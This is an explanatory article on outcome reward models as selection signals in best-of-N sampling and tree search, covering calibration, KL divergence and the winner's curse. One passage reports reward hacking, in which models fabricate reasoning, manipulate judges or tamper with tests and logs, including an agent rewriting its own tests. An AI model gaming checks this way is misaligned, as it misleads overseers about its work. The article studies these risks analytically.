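# Outcome reward models as control signals in best-of-N sampling and tree search, and why their calibration matters for safety

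## Outcome reward models, best-of-N sampling and tree search

An outcome reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a finished attempt at a task, usually with an estimated probability that the attempt is correct. Its main use is to select among several attempts at the same question. A language model, called the generator, produces these attempts, called candidates. The outcome reward model scores each candidate, and the system returns the one with the best score. Some generators are agents, which work through a task in many steps and call tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser. For an agent, a candidate is one whole run, and the record of its messages, tool calls and results is the trajectory.

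Researchers call the general approach test-time scaling because it uses extra computation to answer a question without changing the generator's weights. Outcome reward models are one kind of verifier, a term that *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses for any mechanism that scores a language model's outputs for quality or correctness.

A small arithmetic problem shows how the parts work. A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20. How many rolls are left? The answer is 16.

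### Training an outcome reward model

The standard recipe goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI team used models of the GPT-3 family, which often made a single mistake in a chain of simple calculations and could not recover from it. The team released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 human-written grade-school math problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned a generator on the 7,500 training problems, then sampled 100 solutions to each problem and labelled them correct or incorrect based only on whether the final answer matched the known one. This produced about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone having to read them. The team then trained a second language model, the verifier, to predict the label from the problem and the solution.

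The output can be read as a probability because of the training objective. Cobbe and colleagues penalised the squared difference between the score r and the label, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. If 70% of the solutions with certain recognisable features are correct, the average penalty on them is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which is smallest at r = 0.7, the true share. Cross-entropy, the other common objective, is also smallest at r = 0.7, and switching to it made a negligible difference in their experiments. A real network only approximates this minimum, and only for solutions like those in its training data, so its calibration (how well scores agree with observed frequencies) has to be measured separately.

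Many later outcome reward models take the score directly from the words a language model might write next. At every position such a model computes a number, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Developers put the problem and the solution in front of the model, ask whether the solution is correct, and read off the logits for "yes" and "no", l_yes and l_no. The score is

r = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no)).

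The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. With l_yes = 2.0 and l_no = 0.6, the score is about 0.80, and adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change it. Training on labelled attempts raises the difference for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. Cobbe and colleagues used a closely related design, in which they reserved one special token for the verdict and learned two parameters that scale and shift its logit.

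Labelling solutions by their final answer is easy, but some flawed solutions get labelled correct. A solution to the baker's problem that runs "20 − 12 = 8, and 8 × 2 = 16" makes no sense but counts as correct because it ends in 16. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged such false positives. They also showed a case in which the verifier gave a low score to a solution with a faulty explanation and the right final answer. Under the labelling rule, that low score is an error, though most teachers would agree with it. An outcome reward model therefore estimates the chance that its labelling rule would mark an attempt as correct. If the rule is poor, this will differ from the chance that the attempt is sound.

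At test time the team drew 100 solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. With small training sets, the verifier didn't help. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led the team to suspect that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues and did little real checking. Accuracy rose as they ranked more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a wide enough search will find. Letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer improved performance further. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions,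 or about the top 30 of 3,200.

### Other kinds of verifier

Preference reward models also score whole answers, but they learn from comparisons in which people or another model pick the better of two answers. Training fits the scores so that the probability of preferring answer a to answer b is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))). Adding 5 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. The zero point can also differ between questions, because nearly all the comparisons are between answers to the same question. Such scores can rank the answers to the baker's problem, but they don't give the probability that the best one is right. Papers use the term "outcome reward model" inconsistently. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes "outcome-level" reward models as learning from preference rankings, whereas Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs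 on checked answers.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Given "3 × 12 = 32, and 32 − 20 = 12", it should give the multiplication a low score and the subtraction a high one. This locates the error, but training the model requires labels for individual steps.

A value model scores an unfinished attempt by how likely it is to succeed, which can differ from whether the steps so far are correct. In the baker's problem, "20 − 12 = 8" is correct arithmetic but a poor first step. One network can serve as both outcome reward model and value model. The default verifier of Cobbe and colleagues predicted the final label after every token of the solution, so it produced a running estimate as well as a final score. It ended up more accurate than a version that predicted only at the end, which overfitted, although dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training)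 largely closed the gap.

Executable tests need no learned scorer. For a programming task, the system runs each candidate program and checks whether it passes the tests. The result is definite, but it covers only the behavior the tests exercise, so insecure code can pass, as Dorner and colleagues point out.

Where nobody can write a test, developers often use a language-model judge, a general-purpose model instructed to assess the candidate. It works in any domain, but Dorner and colleagues describe its accuracy as far from perfect. Some judges write out a critique before the verdict. Zhang and colleagues built one that can also run Python code to check a calculation, and its score is the probability it assigns to the token "True" at the end. They built it because ordinary judges, when reading a plausible but flawed solution, tend to carry the flaw into their own reasoning.

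Zhang and colleagues also compared the kinds of verifier on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, with 128 candidates per problem. Selection with a 70-billion-parameter outcome-level reward model gave 55.4% correct answers. A process reward model with a tenth as many parameters reached 70.2%, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model acting as judge reached 72.4%, and their own tool-using judge, also built on a 4-billion-parameter model, reached 79.0%. These results don't establish a ranking of verifier types, because another process reward model in the same comparison reached only 31.0%. The paper's description also suggests that the outcome-level models were trained on preferences. If so, their results are weak evidence about verifiers trained on checked mathematical answers.

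### Four ways to use a score

Suppose the generator produces four candidates for the baker's problem, in this order, and an outcome reward model gives them these invented scores.

| Candidate | Working | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 12 = 32; 32 − 20 = 12 | 12 | 0.35 |
| B | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 + 20 = 56 | 56 | 0.10 |
| C | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 20 = 16 | 16 | 0.81 |
| D | 12 + 12 + 12 = 36; 36 − 20 = 16 | 16 | 0.74 |

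Best-of-N sampling draws a fixed number N of candidates and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 4 it returns C.

Rejection sampling draws candidates one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the system discards A and B, returns C and never draws D. At 0.3, it returns A, which is wrong. The average number of draws is one divided by the chance that a candidate passes, so if one in five passes, the average is five draws. Dorner and colleagues note that in practice an operator controls the amount of compute only indirectly, through the threshold, and that the draws are hard to run in parallel.

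Beam search builds solutions step by step and keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each stage. With a beam of two, the generator might propose the opening steps "3 × 12 = 36", "3 × 12 = 32", "3 + 12 = 15" and "20 − 12 = 8". A value model scores all four, and the search keeps the highest-scoring two, perhaps the two multiplications. The generator continues both, and the scoring and selection repeat until the solutions are complete. The search never returns to dropped partial solutions, so one bad score early on can eliminate the only one that leads to the right answer.

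Monte Carlo tree search can go back. Coulom introduced it for computer Go, and it later became a core component of the Go program AlphaGo. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe the version for language models as a cycle of four phases:

1. Selection follows the tree of steps tried so far, favouring branches with good average results but also branches with few visits.
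2. Expansion adds a new step from the generator.
3. Simulation completes the solution from that point and scores the result, which is where an outcome reward model can come in.
4. Backpropagation uses the score to update the averages of all the steps on the path.

In the baker's problem, a completion that begins with "3 × 12 = 36" might score 0.81 and one that begins with "20 − 12 = 8" might score 0.15. The search would then spend most later cycles extending the multiplication, but would occasionally return to the subtraction in case its low score was bad luck.

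In all four procedures, the score is a control signal because it determines what the system outputs or does next. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this use of a reward from its use in reinforcement learning. In search, the reward guides work on one problem without changing the model's parameters, whereas reinforcement learning uses it to update those parameters, which affects the model's later behaviour on other tasks.

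The proxy reward is the quantity the system can compute, here the verifier's score. The true reward measures what users want, and here it is 1 if the answer is 16 and 0 otherwise. If the table had a fifth candidate that was neatly written but wrong, with a score of 0.90, best-of-5 would return it. The output's proxy reward would rise from 0.81 to 0.90, but its true reward would fall from 1 to 0.

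That fifth candidate did not change the coverage, the chance that at least one of the N candidates is correct (also called pass@N). If each draw is independently correct with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a generator that is right 30% of the time has a coverage of 97% after ten draws. Best-of-N accuracy equals coverage only if the verifier is perfect. Coverage is therefore an upper limit on accuracy, and any shortfall comes from the verifier's errors. Coverage itself depends on the generator. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their generator for longer, the accuracy of a single answer kept improving, but coverage over 100 draws fell sharply because the model had become overconfident and its solutions too similar. They therefore stopped after two passes through the data.

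### Who selects this way today

For some of Claude 4's reported results on four benchmarks in software engineering, science and mathematics, Anthropic sampled several sequences and selected the single best "via an internal scoring model". The newsletter Interconnects, in *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, quotes this from the fine print of the launch post. It calls the presentation arguably misleading because users had no access to the configuration behind those scores.

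According to the methodology notes to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* announcement, from September 2025, the company ran multiple attempts in parallel on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. It discarded code changes that broke the visible tests in the repository and let an internal scoring model choose among the rest. This raised the result from 77.2% to 82.0%. Anthropic gives only the combined figure, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tests and how much from the scorer. It does not disclose the number of attempts. It also does not say how it trained the scorer, so outsiders cannot tell whether the "scoring model" is an outcome reward model, a preference reward model or a judge.

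Other statements give less detail. A footnote in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, from November 2025, reports that the model's score on a take-home engineering exam relied on a method that selects among multiple "tries", but doesn't explain how it selects. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes gpt-5-thinking-pro, which ChatGPT users can choose, as the company's thinking model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". That phrase could refer to a learned scorer, a majority vote or a model that merges the attempts. Anthropic's later *Claude Opus 4.8* announcement describes Claude running hundreds of parallel subagents in one coding session and checking the outputs before it reports back. In its example, a migration of a large codebase, the project's existing test suite is the standard the work must meet.

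All Hands AI, the smaller developer behind the coding agent OpenHands, has been more open. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* explains that the company uses tests to filter out failing code changes, then returns the run that its own trained critic scores highest. Making five attempts instead of one raised its score on the benchmark from 60.6% to 66.4%. The company notes that other entrants had already tried choosing among several solutions, generally by prompting an existing model such as Claude.

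## What changes when a score selects instead of only measuring

Suppose a team runs a system that returns one sampled answer per question, and an outcome reward model scores the answers for a weekly quality report. If the scores are wrong, the report is wrong, but users still get the same answers. Then the team changes the system to sample 100 answers per question and return the highest-scoring one. The reward model makes the same kinds of mistakes, but they now affect which answer users get.

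For a fixed question and generator, let Q_r be the probability distribution over what the system outputs or does next when it uses the scoring function r. The score is a passive evaluator if Q_r stays the same whatever function replaces r, and a control signal if some replacement would change Q_r. An engineer can usually check which it is by randomly shuffling the scores among the candidates. This would spoil a weekly report of the scores without changing any answers, but in best-of-100 sampling it would make the output an ordinary random draw from the generator.

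The same reward model can be a passive evaluator in one system and a control signal in another, depending on how each system uses the score. The score's role can also change over time. If the team reads the weekly report and rewrites the prompt to raise the average, the score becomes a control signal for next month's answers. The economist Charles Goodhart had this kind of use in mind when he wrote that a pattern in past data tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (the original wording of his law, quoted in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*).

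If every score is off by an independent random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of 100 scores is off by only about 0.1, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. The errors don't cancel when the system picks the candidate with the highest score, because candidates with large positive errors are more likely to be picked.

### The distribution that best-of-N produces

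Let p(y) be the probability density with which the generator produces candidate y, and let F(t) be the chance that a single draw scores at most t. Assume that scores are continuous, so that ties never occur. For y to win, one of the N draws has to be y and the other N − 1 all have to score lower. Any of the N draws could be the winner, so the density of the output is

q(y) = N · p(y) · F(r(y))^(N−1).

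Best-of-N multiplies the generator's density by a factor that depends only on N and the candidate's percentile in the score distribution. For N = 100, the factor is close to 100 at the very top, 37 at the 99th percentile, 0.62 at the 95th and 0.003 at the 90th. Only candidates in roughly the top 4.5% become more likely than under the generator alone.

Real language models have finitely many possible outputs, and the same output can be drawn more than once. For this case, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-N selects a given output y. It is the chance that all N draws score at most r(y), the score of y, minus the chance that all N score strictly below r(y).

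Researchers usually measure how far selection moves the output from the generator with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the outputs of the selecting system. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-N the calculation is short. Write u for the winner's percentile, F(r(y)), as a number between 0 and 1. The log ratio is log N + (N − 1) log u. The highest of N uniform random numbers has density N·u^(N−1), and under that density log u averages −1/N. The divergence is therefore

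log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 3.6 nats for N = 100.

For years, papers such as Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treated this formula as exact for language models. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound and not always exact. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As N grows, the higher-scoring output becomes almost certain to be selected, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that N draws will almost never repeat one. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also proved the bound, under broader conditions, and showed when equality holds, which includes the continuous case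 above.

### The winner's curse

The winner's curse takes its name from auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million (*Decision System Engineering*, 2026). *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows more generally that an option chosen for having the highest estimated value will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "winner's curse" to best-of-N.

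A model with two normal distributions shows the size of the effect. Suppose each candidate's true quality and the scorer's error are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is their sum. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51 as the average maximum of 100 standard normal draws, so the top score among 100 candidates averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score. The winner's average score of 3.55 is therefore about 1.77 quality and 1.77 error.

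| Candidates | Winner's average score | Quality in it | Error in it | Quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Selection still helps in this model, since the winner among 100 is much better than a random draw. But the scorer's error makes the winner look 1.77 better than it is. It also makes the system miss better candidates, so the winner is 0.73 worse than the one a perfect scorer would pick.

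Halving every score removes the overstatement. Half of any score equals the average quality of the candidates with that score, so the winner's halved score of 1.77 is an unbiased estimate of its quality. Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normal variables with mean 0, which is to multiply the score by the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the error had three times the variance of quality, the factor would be a quarter.

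Halving the scores doesn't change the choice, however, because the same candidate still scores highest, so the 0.73 is still lost. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the corresponding point about randomised experiments, where regret, the loss compared with the best option, depends only on which treatment the experimenter selects and not on the estimate for it. Conversely, a proxy can have quite the wrong scale and still select perfectly, provided it always rises with the true reward, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues note in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (2026).

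Correcting the scores can change the choice when some are noisier than others. Suppose candidate A scores 3.0 with an error variance of 1, and candidate B scores 3.5 with an error variance of 3. The corrected values are 1.5 for A and 0.875 for B, so the order flips. In this case, the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler propose for each estimate improves the decision as well as the forecast. The adjustment requires knowing how noisy each score is, and a single reward model score doesn't include that information.

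Gao and colleagues point out that true quality always rises with the score when errors are independent and normal, so the model can't produce the fall in true reward at large N that both they and Khalaf and colleagues observed.

### Degrees of control

A score has the least control when it is used once to rerank a fixed set of candidates. An error can only replace one existing candidate with another. Only the order of the scores matters, so an error that inflates the score of every answer to a question by the same amount is harmless. If the operator keeps all the candidates, they can choose again later with a better scorer.

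With a threshold, the level of the score matters as well as the ranking. Suppose the scorer overrates every answer to a certain type of question by 0.2. Reranking would return the same answer as before, but a system that stops at the first score above 0.8 would accept answers that should score only just above 0.6. It would also stop before generating later candidates that might have revealed the mistake.

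Accepting only candidates that score above a threshold also selects for upward errors in the score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose a proposed change makes a system worse by an amount e, and its effect is measured with normal noise of standard deviation e. Across all measurements, the error averages zero. But if the system accepts the change only when it measures an improvement, which happens about 16% of the time, the error in the accepted cases averages 1.53e. In those cases, the change appears on average to improve the system by about e/2, when it actually makes it worse by e.

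A system can also use scores to divide a budget among questions or candidates. For example, a system with 1,000 draws for ten questions might make a few draws on each and use the rest where the best score so far is low. It would stop working on a question if a wrong answer scored 0.95, and if a correct answer scored only 0.30, it would give that question draws that another question needed. A scoring error on one question can therefore worsen the answer to a different one. Budget rules also affect which errors are discovered. Hu and Tang mention that GEPA, a tool that improves prompts automatically, scores each proposal on a small batch before running a full evaluation. The full evaluation can catch a bad proposal that scored well on the small batch by chance, but a good proposal that scored badly may never be tested again.

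When scores direct a search, they influence which candidates are generated. Under reranking, coverage depends only on the generator and N, but a beam search can lower it by dropping a sound first step. Divergence also accumulates across steps. If a system samples four versions of each step and keeps the best, each step can add as much as 0.64 nats of divergence, and ten steps can add as much as 6.4. Best-of-N on complete solutions would need an N of nearly 1,600 to reach the same divergence, yet the stepwise search generates only as much text as four complete solutions.

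In some systems the winner becomes the starting point for the next attempt, so an error in one round carries over into the next. Hu and Tang studied this in loops where Qwen language models rewrote their own task instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of test items. They held out another 600 items to estimate true accuracy. In runs where they scored every candidate on these held-out items, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements. In a pre-registered study, the final instruction's score on the loop's own items exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop used 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

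They also describe a possible side effect they call lock-in. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score on the reused items, so a better rewrite may fail to beat it. Their data fit this explanation but don't isolate it as the cause. The noise in their loops came from having few test items, so adding items reduced it. But a learned reward model that overrates a certain style of answer will keep overrating it no matter how many such answers it scores, so these figures offer no reassurance about using one in a loop.

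Using a score as a training reward changes the generator's weights, so a scoring error on one set of questions can alter answers to questions the scorer never saw. Training can also move the generator much further from its original behaviour than best-of-N sampling does. The divergence of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N, whereas Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a divergence penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 draws per question to diverge that far.

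*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that the errors a model exploits change as its capabilities and the pressure on it grow. The model may begin by exploiting surface features such as length or an agreeable tone, then fabricate reasoning, then manipulate the judge, and finally tamper with tests or logs. The paper offers this as a unifying hypothesis, and it mostly concerns training. Reranking can still return a run in which an agent rewrote its own tests, if that run is among the N candidates and scores well. Training on that score would make the generator produce such runs more often.

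### Does it matter, if selection only picks from what the generator already produces?

A defender of best-of-N could reply that it only returns answers the generator might have given anyway, so a generator that is safe to sample from once should be safe to sample from 100 times.

This is partly right, because best-of-N offers guarantees that training does not. Since F is never greater than 1, best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as before, and an output that the generator never produces stays impossible. The operator knows the maximum divergence in advance, and it is low compared with what training can reach. The weights also don't change, so switching off the selection immediately restores the original behaviour.

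Best-of-N sampling can make a rare mistake up to N times as likely, which is a large increase when N is large. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a certain kind of mistake, and the scorer rates these answers above all others. Best-of-N returns such an answer whenever it draws at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N. This probability is 0.1% at N = 1, 9.5% at N = 100, and 63% at N = 1,000, even though the generator is the same. The same arithmetic holds if the rare answer is unsafe instead of merely wrong.

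A low KL divergence doesn't rule this out. Raising the share of these answers from 0.1% to 9.5% takes only 0.34 nats, less than a tenth of the 3.6 that best-of-100 allows. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that a very small but well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget. Even 3.6 nats is a larger change than it sounds. Mroueh also gives a formula for the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For best-of-100 with continuous scores, the distance is about 0.945. Someone who saw a single answer's score and knew how the generator's scores are distributed could tell whether the answer came from the plain generator or from best-of-100 about 97% of the time.

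The objection is also a poor guide to testing. A developer who examines 500 single answers from this generator has a 61% chance of never seeing the mistake, and might reasonably call it rare. But users of the best-of-100 system would get it on nearly one question in ten. A test therefore has to sample from the whole system, with the same scorer and N that users will get.

Selection can make a rare output common. If a generator is right 1% of the time, drawing 100 samples and selecting with a perfect verifier yields a correct answer 63% of the time. Selecting from N samples can equally make a rare mistake that scores well up to N times more likely, so the result depends on which outputs score highest.

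The reassurance also weakens as the score gains control. In the stepwise search that keeps the best of four at each of ten steps, an output can become up to 4^10 (about a million) times more likely, rather than 4 times. Once selected outputs feed the next attempt or serve as training data, later candidates no longer come from the original generator, so it is no longer true that selection only picks from what that generator already produces.

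## Calibration, discrimination and ranking

If a score is calibrated, 80% of the candidates with a score of 0.8 are correct. The score discriminates well if correct candidates tend to score higher than wrong ones. A verifier can have either property without the other, and which one matters depends on how the system uses the score.

### Four measures

Suppose an outcome reward model scores 20 candidates for one question, six of them correct, and gives only three different scores.

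| Score | Candidates | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0 |

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts the candidates into bins by score and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of candidates that are correct. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of candidates in each bin. In the example it is (5 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.10 + 10 × 0) / 20 = 0.10. A model that scored every candidate 0.3 would have an ECE of zero, because 30% of the candidates are correct, but its scores would not help to choose among them.

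The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the label, which Cobbe and colleagues minimised in training. In the example it is 0.19. Replacing the three scores with the observed shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 lowers it to 0.165, so miscalibration accounts for 0.025 of the 0.19. The remaining 0.165 arises because some correct and wrong candidates receive the same score. The constant score of 0.3 has a Brier score of 0.21, which is worse than the original model's despite its perfect ECE.

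The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Six correct and 14 wrong candidates make 84 pairs. The correct candidate scores higher in 54 of them and ties in 21, so the AUC is (54 + 10.5) / 84, or about 0.77. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. A threshold of 0.9 accepts three of the six correct candidates, a true positive rate of 50%, and two of the 14 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 14%. A threshold of 0.5 gives rates of 83% and 36%, and a threshold of 0.1 accepts everything. The curve starts at the origin and joins the points for all thresholds, with the strictest at the bottom left. The area under the curve is the AUC.

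### Recalibration does not change the winner

A function g is strictly increasing if g(a) is greater than g(b) whenever a is greater than b. The candidate with the highest score r also has the highest g(r), so for every N, best-of-N selects the same candidate with either score. Squaring the scores in the example gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. This raises the ECE from 0.10 to 0.135 but does not change the AUC, the ROC curve or any selection.

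The same holds for temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that divides the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits by a constant. It can make a badly overconfident verifier well calibrated without changing any best-of-N choice. The adjustment can even differ from question to question without affecting these choices. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) notes this for constants added to all the scores for one prompt.

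Ordinary calibration therefore does not determine which candidate is selected. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, report results consistent with this from a comparison of verifiers on solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Two of them were a probe, which is a small network that reads the generator's internal state at the end of its answer, and a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.121 compared with 0.216 for the reward model. But their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.884 and 0.883, and so was their accuracy when choosing among 64 candidates, at 33.4% and 33.9%.

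The argument requires a strictly increasing change, but some recalibration methods merge scores. Suppose a developer puts the scores 0.9 and 0.5 from the example into one bin and gives all ten candidates the observed share of 0.5. The ECE drops to zero, but best-of-N can no longer tell the two groups apart. When N is large, its pick is correct 50% of the time, compared with 60% before the merge. Judges that answer with a whole number from 1 to 5 lose information similarly. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that coarse scoring leads to many ties, and that a single fine-grained evaluation matched the average of 16 evaluations by a coarse judge.

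The change must also be the same for all candidates on the question, so the argument doesn't apply to corrections for noise or length that differ between candidates. It applies only to rules that depend on the order of the scores, which excludes fixed thresholds, weighted votes and tree searches that balance average scores against visit counts.

### What determines accuracy on one question

Dorner and colleagues proved that for a single question, best-of-N accuracy depends on only two things besides N: the generator's accuracy p and the verifier's ROC curve. Write T(F) for the true positive rate at the threshold where the false positive rate is F. Then

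accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) · N · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

The formula subtracts the chance that a wrong candidate wins. Any of the N draws could be that candidate, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. With the threshold set at the wrong candidate's score, each other draw falls below it with probability ψ(F), and all N − 1 of them must do so for that candidate to win. The integral averages the chance of winning over the wrong candidates, whose values of F are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

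If the 20 candidates in the example represent the generator's long-run behaviour, accuracy is 30% for one draw, 41% for two, 54% for five and 59% for ten. It then levels off at 60%, although coverage is already 97% at ten draws.

With two draws, the formula reduces to p² + 2p(1 − p) · AUC. Either both candidates are correct, or one is correct and the AUC gives the chance that it wins. The AUC therefore determines how much the second draw helps, but for large N only the part of the ROC curve near the origin matters. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, accuracy approaches

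mp / (mp + 1 − p).

The slope m is how many times likelier a correct candidate is than a wrong one to reach the very highest scores. With p = 0.2 and m = 10, the accuracy limit is 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71, because the verifier multiplies a random candidate's odds of being correct, 1 to 4, by ten. Reaching 95% on the same question would take a slope of 76. If the verifier gives some correct answers a score that no wrong answer gets, the limit is 100%. Dorner and colleagues showed that rejection sampling approaches the same limits as its threshold rises.

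Two verifiers with equal AUC can have very different limits on accuracy. Suppose verifier A scores 50% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones high, while verifier B scores 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones high. All other answers get a low score. Both have an AUC of 0.725, and with p = 0.2 both reach 27% accuracy with two draws. As N grows, A approaches 71% and B approaches 32%. A verifier used this way can miss half the correct answers, because the generator will supply others, as long as it gives few wrong answers its top score. *SWE-RM* (2025) found the reverse in software engineering, where two verifiers whose AUCs differed by 0.095 produced similar selection gains.

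*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) states the large-N result in terms of local precision, which is the share of correct candidates among those with about a given score. As N grows, the winner's score approaches the top of the range, so accuracy converges to the local precision there, provided that this settles to a limit. In the example, the limit is 60%, the share of candidates scoring 0.9 that are correct. A system that picks at random among all candidates above a threshold gets the average precision above the threshold instead.

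Returning the highest-scoring candidate is more accurate than picking among those a judge accepts on some datasets but not on others. Iyengar compared the two methods on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers. On the MATH-500 problems, the candidate with the highest Weaver score was right 86–93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that a language-model judge accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the candidate with the highest Weaver score was right about 43% of the time, while a single judge call gave 46–49%.

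Calibration is also hard to measure at the top of the score range. If a developer labels 1,000 candidates for one question, only ten are in the top 1%, and if seven of those are correct, the estimated 70% accuracy has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Iyengar's forecast of the accuracy of choosing among a coding agent's runs was 5 points too high when it used the observed distribution of score errors, and 7 points too low when it used a distribution with normal tails instead.

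A developer also cannot safely extrapolate accuracy from small N. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a verifier's accuracy approaches a limit below 100% as N grows, other verifiers exist that match it arbitrarily closely up to any chosen N but then approach 0% or 100%. If the share of correct answers never falls as the verifier's score rises, accuracy cannot decline with N, but it could still approach 100%. In their experiment with one GSM8K question, verifiers performed almost identically up to three draws and then diverged. Across the whole GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters performed equally well at low compute, and a noticeable gap appeared only with more samples.

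### Calibration across tasks and within a task

Evaluators usually pool candidates from many tasks before computing ECE or AUC, which can be misleading. Suppose the generator always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. The verifier scores every candidate either 0.9 or 0.1, giving 0.9 to 90% of candidates on the solvable tasks and to 10% on the others.

Pooled over all tasks, 90% of the candidates with a score of 0.9 are correct, as are 10% of those with a score of 0.1. The ECE is zero and the AUC is 0.9. Suppose the system draws 20 candidates per task and returns the one with the highest score. On a solvable task, it almost certainly finds a candidate with a score of 0.9. On an unsolvable task, it finds one with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Therefore, 1 / (1 + 0.88), or about 53%, of the selected candidates with a score of 0.9 are correct. This share would be 74%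 with four draws and 61% with ten.

The verifier in this example detects which tasks are easy but can't improve the choice within any of them, so accuracy is 50% for every N. The limit formula holds for one task at a time. Applying it to the pooled values would predict 90%, because the pooled ROC curve has a slope of 9 and the average accuracy is 0.5.

Real verifiers show a milder version of this. Iyengar examined 22 runs of a coding agent on each of 492 software issues. A language model estimated the probability that each code change was correct. The AUC was 0.79 when all runs were pooled, but 0.75 within an issue. An issue's average score correlated at 0.59 with the share of runs that resolved it, so some of the pooled AUC came from telling easy issues from hard ones.

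A score that is calibrated within every task stays calibrated after selection. Suppose that, on each task, 80% of the candidates with a score of 0.8 are correct. Once the task is fixed, the draws are independent, so the scores of the other 19 candidates carry no information about whether this one is correct. If it wins with a score of 0.8, its chance of being correct is still 80%. A score that is calibrated only on average across tasks can become miscalibrated after selection, because the other candidates' scores carry information about how hard the task is.

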